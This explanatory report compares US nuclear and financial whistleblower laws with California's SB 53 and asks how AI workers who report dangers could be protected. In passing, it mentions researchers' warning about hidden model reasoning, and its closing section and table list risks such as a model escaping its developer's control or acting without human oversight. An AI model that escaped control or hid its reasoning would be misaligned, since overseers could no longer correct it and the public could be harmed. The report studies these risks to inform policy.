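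These cases can't show how often AI companies punish people for raising concerns. When an employee reports a danger and her manager fixes it, newspapers usually don't cover it, which makes the industry look worse than it is. They also don't cover the employee who keeps quiet for fear of losing $3 million in shares, and that omission makes the industry look better than it is.

These cases also don't show that OpenAI treats its critics worse than other companies do. OpenAI is one of the largest and most closely watched AI developers, and in 2024 it released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it. A company that still enforced such promises could easily have fewer public complaints against it.

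## How are nuclear workers who report dangers protected?

Federal law has protected American nuclear workers from retaliation since 1978. Under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, a worker fired for reporting a danger can ask the Labor Department to reinstate her. Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can penalise her employer. The NRC can't award her lost pay and the Labor Department can't act against the plant's licence, so a worker who wants both outcomes has to complain to both agencies.

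### What Section 211 protects

The U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, which contains Section 211, makes it illegal to punish an employee for:

- telling the employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law
- refusing to do something nuclear law forbids, after telling the employer why it is illegal
- testifying about nuclear law before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding
- starting a proceeding to enforce that law, or helping with one

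The NRC's rule also explicitly covers reports to the NRC. Both rules apply to employees of plant operators, contractors and subcontractors, whatever their job. An engineer who happens to find a colleague's bad test result therefore has the same protection for reporting it as the colleague would.

The right to refuse applies only to illegal acts. Suppose a manager tells a technician to sign off a pump inspection that nobody carried out. The law protects the technician if he says this would falsify a safety record and refuses. This part of the law doesn't protect him for refusing to follow a legal procedure that he thinks is reckless.

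Workers lose their protection if they deliberately break nuclear rules, unless their employer told them to. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) still allows employers to discipline or dismiss whistleblowers for legitimate reasons.

### A claim, step by step

In a nuclear version of the first section's example, the evaluator works at a nuclear plant and finds that the company left a failed pump test out of a report to the NRC. She tells her manager and then the NRC, and five weeks later, on 1 March, the company dismisses her.

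1. **Filing.** She has 180 days, until 28 August, to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. She files on 1 April. The department notifies her employer and the NRC.
2. **Screening.** Her complaint must make an initial case under the contributing-factor test. Even then, the department won't investigate if the company can already prove its side of the test.
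3. **Investigation.** The department has 30 days, until 1 May, to investigate and tell both sides what it found.
4. **Hearing.** If the dispute continues, an administrative law judge hears it. The statute expects an order within 90 days of the complaint, which is 30 June. If the judge recommends a ruling in her favour, the department must order the company to take her back before it makes a final decision.
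5. **Federal court.** If there is still no final decision after a year, she can take the case to a federal district court, which considers it afresh. She loses this option if she caused the delay in bad faith.
6. **Remedies.** If she wins, she gets her job back with back pay, and the company pays her reasonable legal costs if she asks. The department may add compensation for other harm.

Early reinstatement is probably the most valuable part of this procedure. Without it, a company can gain by dragging out a case until the worker runs out of money. An appeal doesn't suspend the department's order unless the court orders it. But a reinstated worker returns to the managers who just dismissed her, so some workers would rather settle.

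### What Congress had to repair

The original law, then called Section 210, was much weaker. A 1978 Senate report in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* describes it as protecting employees who had testified, given evidence or brought suit. The law didn't clearly cover a worker who had only told her boss. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that such a worker wasn't protected, though other courts disagreed. The gap made little sense, because the NRC encourages workers to take problems to management first.

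Workers also had 30 days to file a complaint. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, reported uranium contamination to her managers and the NRC in 1984. In May the company told her she would lose her job unless she found another post there, and in July it fired her. A Labor Department judge ruled in her favour, but the Secretary of Labor threw out the complaint because she had filed it in August, more than 30 days after the May notice. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed her to sue under state law instead.

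In 1992, Congress rewrote the section to protect internal reports and refusals, extend the deadline to 180 days, introduce early reinstatement and adopt the contributing-factor test. The rewrite also confirmed that workers keep any rights they have under state law. In 2005, Congress added the route to federal court so that delays at the Labor Department could no longer hold up a claim indefinitely. It also extended the law to the NRC and the Energy Department as employers.

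The nuclear whistleblower law took 27 years to get from its first version to its present one. AI legislators can copy the repaired version and have no good reason to repeat the original 30-day deadline.

### What the NRC does about retaliation

Under 10 CFR 50.7, the NRC can fine an employer or suspend or revoke its licence. The NRC (2007) amended its rules to clarify that it can also fine contractors and subcontractors. The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026).

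Actual fines are much smaller. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed a total of $203,400 in fines for all violations in 2025, none of them against reactor operators. The NRC issued a notice of violation without a fine in 79% of its more serious cases. It considers this a good sign because it suggests that companies find and correct their own violations. It is plausible that companies do this for badly kept radiation logs, but they have much less reason to look for their own retaliation against workers.

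Before the NRC investigates a retaliation complaint, the worker must give facts suggesting four things: she raised a concern, her employer took action against her, the people responsible knew about the concern, and the concern was at least part of the reason for the action. In 2024, 41% of complaints from reactor workers met this standard, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints it received in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open, so some may yet be substantiated. Of the complaints that had met the standard and been closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew.

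The NRC's investigators opened 23 retaliation cases in fiscal 2025, up from 10 in fiscal 2022, according to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report*.

The NRC may also offer the two sides mediation before it investigates. It made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled. A worker might well prefer a quick settlement to a year of interviews. But the NRC normally drops its own case after a settlement, so a company can pay one employee and avoid any public finding that it retaliated.

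A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule on transporting nuclear material, *Employee protection* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars any employment agreement or settlement that would even discourage a worker from giving the NRC information. The rule for reactors contains the same ban.

### How the NRC handles the safety problem

The dismissed engineer could be right that the pump is faulty even if the company fired her for poor work. Under Section 211, the NRC may not delay dealing with a substantial safety hazard because a related employment case is under way. If the Labor Department decides that the company did not retaliate, the NRC must ignore that decision when it judges whether the hazard exists.

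Workers can report by phone, email or letter, or by talking to an NRC inspector. NRC staff who receive a report must pass it to an allegation coordinator, who normally acknowledges it within 30 days. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, a review board can then send inspectors, open an investigation, refer the matter to another agency, ask the company to look into it, or decide that no action is necessary. The NRC aims to finish simple cases within six months and tells the worker what it concluded.

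The NRC shares the worker's name only with staff who need to know it. She can also stay anonymous, although the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* warns that many NRC telephones display the caller's number. The NRC may reveal her identity if public safety or a court order requires it, or if she has gone public herself. She can't keep her identity secret in a retaliation complaint, because investigators have to ask the employer why it dismissed her. The NRC normally won't pursue such a complaint if she insists on confidentiality.

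The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. Each allegation can contain several concerns. Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about users of nuclear materials, such as fuel plants and hospitals. The rest weren't necessarily false. For example, one anonymous report about the Quad Cities plant in Illinois was too vague to check. A rate of about 22% is quite good for reactors, where government inspectors are already on site looking for the same problems.

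### A workplace without fear

The NRC uses the term "safety conscious work environment" for a workplace where staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. It calls a workplace "chilled" when several people or whole teams believe that management discourages reports. The NRC set out its expectations in a 1996 policy statement and added a broader one on safety culture in 2011, but neither is binding. It can fine a company for retaliating against a particular worker, but not simply for having a chilled workplace.

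The NRC looks for workplaces where people are afraid to raise safety concerns, partly by counting reports. In 2024 it received three allegations about a typical reactor site from the site's own workers or anonymous sources. It received 20 about Saint Lucie in Florida and 11 about Quad Cities, so it examined both. Inspectors at Quad Cities spoke to 179 people and found the atmosphere adequate. A high count can therefore mean that workers are afraid to talk to their managers or that they are comfortable talking to the regulator, and a count of zero is just as hard to interpret.

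#### Saint Lucie

In June 2024 the NRC completed a routine inspection at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, in which its team interviewed 12 people from four departments, who said they felt free to raise concerns. A specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. These interviews showed that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. An AI regulator that interviewed a dozen employees from the wrong teams could easily miss a similar problem.

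The NRC also received six retaliation complaints from Saint Lucie that year. It substantiated none of them, and a third of the workers chose not to pursue theirs. The operators still had good reason to think that speaking up was unwelcome. The NRC sent no plant a formal "chilling effect letter" in 2024, but it inspected Saint Lucie again in December 2024 and March 2025, and found no new problems on the March visit. Allegations from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. That suggests the pressure worked, though fewer reports could also mean that people gave up on reporting.

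#### Millstone and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The best-known failure was at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In 1993 the NRC fined its owner, Northeast Utilities, $100,000 over its treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported faulty instruments. Another engineer, George Galatis, found that the company was moving hot fuel into a storage pool much sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. He argued with his managers for about two years, then petitioned the NRC in August 1995. NRC staff had known about the practice for years and had not stopped it.

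All three reactors were out of service by the end of March 1996, the month *Time* put Galatis on its cover. The NRC refused to let them restart until, among other things, independent monitors had checked how the company treated employees who raised concerns. In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million, its largest fine up to then, for many safety violations. Two of the reactors restarted after more than two years each, and the third never restarted.

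The 1993 fine evidently didn't change how the company treated its engineers. The closure cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and it had to change before it could restart its reactors. The law was on Galatis's side throughout, but he needed the licence enforced, and for years neither his employer nor the NRC did that.

Fines for retaliation have grown since then, but not enough to worry a large company. In August 2020 the NRC proposed to fine the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, $606,942 for retaliating against two employees. The utility contested the fine. It was about three times the total fines the NRC proposed in 2025, but about 0.006% of the utility's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion.

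### What could work for AI

Some of this system depends on things that AI regulation lacks, most importantly a detailed set of rules. If an engineer reports that a pump failed its test, the NRC can compare the result with the plant's licence. For many AI dangers, there is no legal standard for a regulator to check a report against. Section 211 protects internal reports of "an alleged violation", which is adequate in the nuclear industry because most dangers there break some rule. The same words in an AI law would not protect internal reports of dangers that are legal.

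One partial substitute is the developer's own safety policy. Luskin argues that a federal AI whistleblower law should cover reports that a company has ignored its internal safety protocols. A regulator could check such a report against the written policy, much as the NRC checks a report against a licence. But the company writes the policy and would have a reason to make its commitments vague.

The NRC (2026) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, so a worker can report a problem to someone who can inspect it the same day. AI companies have no resident inspectors. In the same announcement, the NRC estimated that its reforms would cut routine inspection hours by 38%, which makes workers' reports more important. At Millstone, the NRC held back a licence until the company treated its staff better, a power no American AI regulator has.

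Congress could extend other parts of the nuclear workers' protections to AI workers without creating an AI regulator. It could give them the 180-day deadline, early reinstatement and the route to federal court, because the Labor Department already handles such claims. It could also easily copy the ban on contracts that discourage reports to the government, which would rule out any exit agreement that made staff ask permission before talking to federal officials.

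Separating the safety problem from the employment dispute may be even more useful in AI than in nuclear power. Under a rule like Section 211's, a regulator could have examined the three OpenAI researchers' warning about hidden reasoning without waiting to find out why the company dismissed them.

An AI regulator with the right to question staff could also copy the interviews at Saint Lucie, since asking people whether they are afraid to speak requires no technical standard. Keeping complainants' identities confidential would be harder. The NRC doesn't publish allegation figures for most of its smaller licensees, because at a small workplace the employer could more easily work out who complained. A frontier developer may have thousands of employees, but the same problem could arise if only a handful have seen a given test result.

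## How do financial whistleblower laws work?

Financial whistleblower laws cover people who report companies that mislead investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, protects workers at public companies from retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewards people who bring evidence to the SEC, the financial markets regulator, sometimes with millions of dollars, and lets them go straight to court if their employer retaliates. Both laws became more relevant to AI on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

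### Two laws with different conditions

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose workers** | Those of public companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Those of any employer, public or private |
| **Subject of the report** | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or fraud against shareholders | Possible breaches of securities law |
| **Recipient** | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
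| **Where to claim** | The Labor Department, within 180 days | Federal court, usually within six years |
| **Back pay** | Full, with interest | Double, with interest |
| **Reward** | None | 10–30% of the money collected |

Under Section 806, a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the company has broken one of the listed laws, as Employment Law Watch explains. She can turn out to be wrong about the fraud and still win her retaliation case. Her claim starts at OSHA, the same Labor Department agency that handles nuclear complaints, and uses the same contributing-factor test. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, she can move the case to a federal court. (A nuclear worker has to wait a year.)

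Dodd-Frank also protects employees of private companies, because these companies sell shares too, and lying to the people who buy them is securities fraud. OpenAI isn't a public company, so Section 806 doesn't cover its staff, but an employee who told the SEC that the company had deceived its investors could claim Dodd-Frank's protection.

### The rulings that set their reach

In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Section 806 protects employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own employees. The two plaintiffs had worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so protecting only a public company's direct employees would have left almost nobody in that industry covered. The dissenters warned that the ruling could cover a babysitter who works for a public company's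 employee. Lower courts have since tended to require some link between the alleged fraud and the public company.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, see a close parallel with outside AI evaluators, who may discover that a developer reported its test results selectively. They note, however, that evaluators' organisations often work with developers through partnerships rather than paid contracts. It is unclear whether an unpaid partner counts as a contractor. Section 806 also protects employees, not organisations, so it probably wouldn't stop a developer from ending its partnership with an evaluator that complained.

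In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects only employees who report to the SEC, because the act defines a whistleblower that way. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him. He had not told the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him, and he had missed the deadline for a Section 806 claim. Most employees go to a manager first, so many lose the stronger protection without knowing it. A well-advised employee now writes to the SEC before she talks to her manager, or on the same day, although employers would prefer that she came to them first.

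#### *Murray v. UBS* and its later course

In February 2012, UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, the analyst who had complained of pressure to skew his research. Stempel and Luthi report in *UBS règle un litige de longue date avec un dénonciateur* that the bank said his job was one of thousands it cut after a $2.3 billion trading loss in London. A jury awarded him $903,300.

The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0 in 2024. Employers' lawyers played down the ruling. Neal, Fink and Vest (2024) argued in *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* that it confirmed a ban on the kind of intentional discrimination that other employment laws already forbid. They are partly right, since a worker must still show that the employer treated him worse because of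 his report. But he doesn't have to show that anyone was angry about it, which would be hard to prove when a manager calmly removes an inconvenient employee.

A year later the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2025) reports that two of the three appeal judges thought this was wrong. According to Claims Journal (2025), Judge Michael Park wrote that a whistleblower's report must actually help cause the dismissal, and the ruling meant UBS did not have to pay the award or another $1.77 million in legal bills.

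Suppose jurors believe that complaints generally make managers wary of an employee, but have no evidence that these managers considered the complaint. They might find for the employee under the trial judge's wording, but they can't under the Second Circuit's. Murray told the Supreme Court that eight other appeals courts accepted the trial judge's looser wording, but the Court declined to hear his case. California falls under the Ninth Circuit, which has used the looser wording, so the split currently favours most American AI workers. In March 2026, 14 years after his dismissal, Murray and UBS agreed in principle to settle.

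### One reward, with numbers

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with penalties and repayments totaling more than $1 million. The award must be between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects.

Suppose an engineer tells the SEC that her employer lied to investors about a model's test results. The SEC orders the company to pay $12 million but collects only $10 million:

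10% × $10 million = $1 million

30% × $10 million = $3 million

She would probably get the full $3 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a rule under which the agency presumes a whistleblower should get the highest percentage if the award won't exceed $5 million and nothing she did counts against her. The presumption applies when the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million. In larger cases, the SEC weighs how useful the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. If it collected $30 million and awarded her 10%, she would again get $3 million.

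She would get nothing if the SEC had ordered the company to pay only $900,000, or if the company had no money left to collect. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted one award that paid nothing for this reason. It also cut eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited too long, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The SEC may increase an award if the whistleblower first used the company's own reporting system.

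Whistleblower awards come from a fund financed by penalties on lawbreakers, so they don't reduce what defrauded investors get back. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

### What the SEC receives and pays

National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives four years of figures. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | People paid | SEC enforcement actions |
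|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | About $158 million | 65 | 348 |

The SEC has awarded whistleblowers about $2.4 billion since its first award in 2012. A few large awards account for much of that money. One whistleblower received $279 million in 2023, almost half of that year's total. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) reports that another received more than $50 million in April 2026, about a third of the 2026 total. Earlier, in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

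Two people account for most of the growth in tips to the SEC. They sent nearly 7,000 in 2023, over 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 of the 27,000 received in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Everyone else sent roughly 11,000 tips in each of 2023 and 2024, and 15,000 in 2025. Any AI regulator that accepts tips from the public will need a quick way to filter out people who send thousands of them. Lawyers interviewed in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) say that AI is now producing a surge of tips, though they expect some good cases among them.

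The last column may matter most for future whistleblowers. Awards often come years after a tip, so the 2026 awards partly reflect cases from busier years. Excluding sums that defendants had already satisfied in other proceedings, the SEC's penalties and repayments in 2026 came to about $860 million, 68% less than the year before. Unless enforcement recovers, there will be less money from which to calculate awards, even if the tips are good.

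### Agreements that keep people from the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone "to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication breaks the rule.

In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be disciplined or even fired if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one whom the statement had stopped, and KBR had never enforced it. The SEC punished the wording alone, which makes sense because when an employee obeys such a clause, there is usually no evidence that it kept them silent.

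The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up any whistleblower reward. Anonymous whistleblowers made a similar allegation against OpenAI in their 2024 complaint.

The SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, seven from one sweep of public companies' employment and exit agreements. Such cases were "notably absent" from the agency's 2025 results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. The rule hasn't changed, but companies' lawyers will notice that the SEC has stopped publicizing cases under it.

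### How workers fare at the Labor Department

Few workers win under Section 806, though it looks generous to them. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that in decisions from its first three years, OSHA ruled for the worker in 3.6% of cases, and workers who appealed to the Labor Department's judges won 6.5%. Many lost before anyone considered why their employer had fired them, because they had missed the deadline (then 90 days) or worked for a company that the department thought the act didn't cover. Gitau and colleagues report that by 2010 the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's direct employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. That year Congress extended the act to such subsidiaries and doubled the deadline.

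Even so, OSHA has continued to find for the worker in only a few percent of Section 806 cases. Considerably more end in settlements, and the department dismisses the largest group. The low win rate may understate how many claims had merit, because companies have good reason to settle the strongest ones before a ruling. But a settlement doesn't necessarily mean the system worked, since a worker without savings may accept a poor one.

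Investigators are supposed to finish within 60 days, but an investigation can easily take most of a year, and appeals add more time. Workers have the right to move to court after 180 days, but this helps only those who can find a lawyer willing to fight a large company, perhaps for as long as Murray's lawyers did.

### Do rewards work?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

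The paper attributes much of this difference to financial rewards. Health-care fraud often cheats the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue over such fraud and keep part of the money recovered. But health care differs from other industries in many other ways. For example, its billing records may make fraud easier for staff to spot.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos dealt with that problem in a 2021 study of False Claims Act cases. They used appeals-court rulings that made it more rewarding to report fraud in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentives became stronger, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of them ended in settlements. If money had mainly attracted opportunists, the share of cases worth joining should have fallen. This is better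 evidence than the health-care comparison, because the same law applied everywhere and only the incentives changed.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied deterrence instead. They compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank with companies already exposed to similar state laws, and found that accounting fraud became less likely in the first group. This finding is less certain than the one about lawsuits because researchers can only estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

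#### The case against paying

Britain's two main financial regulators advised Parliament in 2014 against paying rewards to whistleblowers. They said they had seen no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They thought rewards would benefit only a few people, require an expensive bureaucracy and undermine companies' own reporting systems. They also thought that some people might entrap colleagues or exaggerate, and that a court might distrust a witness who stood to gain from a conviction.

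The claim about evidence was questionable even then, since Dyck and his colleagues had published four years earlier, and it is weaker now. The worry about internal reporting is reasonable in theory, but the SEC found in 2021 that around three-quarters of the employees it had rewarded had first reported the problem internally. That figure excludes everyone whose tip didn't lead to an award. The concern about witnesses is still valid, and prosecutors have to manage it whenever they rely on a paid informant.

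Other parts of the British state have become more willing to pay whistleblowers. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then head of the Serious Fraud Office, called for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, launched a scheme much closer to the American one. HMRC offers informants between 15% and 30% of the tax it recovers in serious cases worth at least £1.5 million.

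### Which AI developers are public companies?

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls its stock market debut the biggest in history. OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

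Whether a worker dismissed by Anthropic can use Section 806 depends on the date of the company's listing. Someone Anthropic dismissed in October 2026 probably can't use it, but someone it dismisses now can. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but that doesn't affect whether Section 806 applies.

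### The example worker under Section 806

Suppose the evaluator from the first section's example works for one of these listed companies. She tells her manager, and then a state official, that a test result is missing from the company's safety report. The company then dismisses her.

Section 806 protects employees whatever their role, so her job doesn't exclude her. The engineer who found the result in a shared folder would have the same protection. The evaluator in London probably would not, because a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Section 806 doesn't cover people who work outside the United States.

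It is harder to show that the law covers what she reported. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, says that the act may protect workers at public companies with AI products, but only if their disclosure involves fraud or a breach of SEC rules. So she must reasonably believe that the omission misled investors about something important to them. She would have a good case if the company had told shareholders that its models passed every dangerous-capability test, and the missing result showed that one had failed. Her case would be weak if the result was left out of a technical document that no investor relied on.

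A company accused of hiding a danger from investors would point to its own warnings. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. A general warning makes it harder to argue that the company hid the danger. It helps less if the company already knew the danger had materialised, because courts have held that describing a past event as a mere possibility can mislead investors.

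SEC rules on internal procedures offer another route. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million, partly because it had no proper system for passing complaints about workplace misconduct to the people who wrote its public filings. An evaluator could similarly argue that her employer has no proper system for passing on dangerous test results. However, in 2026 the SEC brings far fewer cases and concentrates on fraud, so it may not pursue such a complaint.

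Section 806 protection also depends on whom she told. Telling her manager counts, at least if she made clear that the published report was misleading, though she didn't need to cite any statute. Telling the state official doesn't count, because Section 806 covers only reports to federal agencies, Congress and people inside the company. If the company dismissed her purely because she had gone to the state, she would have to rely on California law instead. That defence would be awkward for the company, because it might have to admit breaking California law to avoid liability under Section 806.

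Dodd-Frank wouldn't protect her, because she never wrote to the SEC. If she had sent the agency even one message before she was fired, describing how investors had been misled, she could have had a claim to double back pay and six years to bring it.

### Could rewards work for AI safety?

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is large only if the penalty is large. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a single violation could not meet the SEC's requirement that penalties exceed $1 million. Even without that requirement, a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, while an employee dismissed after one year of a $4 million share grant could lose $3 million. Covering that loss with a 30% reward would require a $10 million penalty.

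European fines can be so large that a percentage-based reward would be excessive. Ten to thirty percent of a €1.5 billion fine is €150–450 million, far more than anyone would need as an incentive to report a violation. A legislature that tied rewards to fines of that size would be wise to cap the rewards.

A stock market listing gives some employees another reason to keep quiet. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, although non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day. An employee who exposed a serious danger during that period might wipe out much of the value of shares she couldn't yet sell.

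Percentage rewards also give people a reason to wait, since a fraud that grows usually leads to a larger penalty. The SEC discourages this by cutting awards for people who delay reporting. Investors may recover some of the money they lose during a delay, but the losses would be irrecoverable if an AI model helped someone release a pathogen while the informant waited.

Rewards are hardest to arrange when the danger is legal. If a developer breaks no rule, there is no penalty for the whistleblower to share, even if the warning prevents a disaster. A government could instead pay fixed sums from a public fund, but an official would then have to decide how much to pay for a warning about something that never happened.

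## Which AI workers do US state laws protect?

Section 806 would not protect the evaluator for telling a state official about the missing test result, but California law might. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of illegality, and since January 2026, SB 53 has added rules for employees who work on AI safety. Neither law protects independent contractors. New York relies on its general law instead of special rules for AI, and that law covers more AI workers than California's does.

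### Reports of illegality in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to every industry. It forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. Employees can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal.

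In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employee makes a protected disclosure even if the recipient already knows about the violation, so the evaluator's employer couldn't defend itself by showing that her manager knew the result was missing. The timing also helps her, because since 2024 California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a report. The employer can rebut this presumption by giving a legitimate reason.

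The main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it doesn't protect workers who report dangerous but legal conduct. If no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, an engineer who warns the state about it has no claim under this section.

SB 53 made the general whistleblower statute more useful by giving developers new legal duties, so employees have more violations they can report. Before 2026, an employee who reported that a safety report was misleading might have struggled to name the law it violated, but now she can cite SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the act's major success, and it benefits every employee, not only safety staff.

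### Handing over trade secrets

An employee who reports an unpublished test result may disclose a trade secret. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives employees and contractors immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The law requires employers to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secrets act from an employee it never told about the immunity.

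The immunity doesn't stop a company from firing a worker, and it doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract. Like section 1102.5, it also doesn't protect an engineer who sends secret test results to an official to report a danger that breaks no law, because he isn't reporting a suspected violation.

### Who counts as a "covered employee"

The whistleblower rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bind any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A worker might have trouble proving that the rules cover her employer, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two companies publicly known to have met this threshold, OpenAI and xAI, though the true number may well have been higher.

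Section 1107 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These are incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, which developers must also report to the state. Section 1107 defines them slightly more broadly than the reporting rule does, because it counts theft of a model's weights even if the theft damages only property. That could matter to information-security staff, who protect the weights. Depending on how broadly one reads the definition of a covered employee, it could include a substantial share of a developer's employees or only the team working on catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but the courts may have to decide.

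### Which dangers qualify

Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53 or a danger that breaks no law. A danger qualifies only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial", threatens public health or safety, and results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

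- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

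| Danger the employee reports | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| A model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen that kills thousands | Yes |
| A model acting alone could attack a hospital network and kill 200 patients | Yes |
| Criminals could direct a model in a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage | Probably not, because people would be supervising the model |
| A model could escape control and cause an accident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else | No, because too few people are harmed |
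| A chatbot could encourage hundreds of users to harm themselves, one at a time | No, because these are separate incidents |
| A model acting alone could steal $2 billion without hurting anyone | Unclear, because it may not endanger public health or safety |

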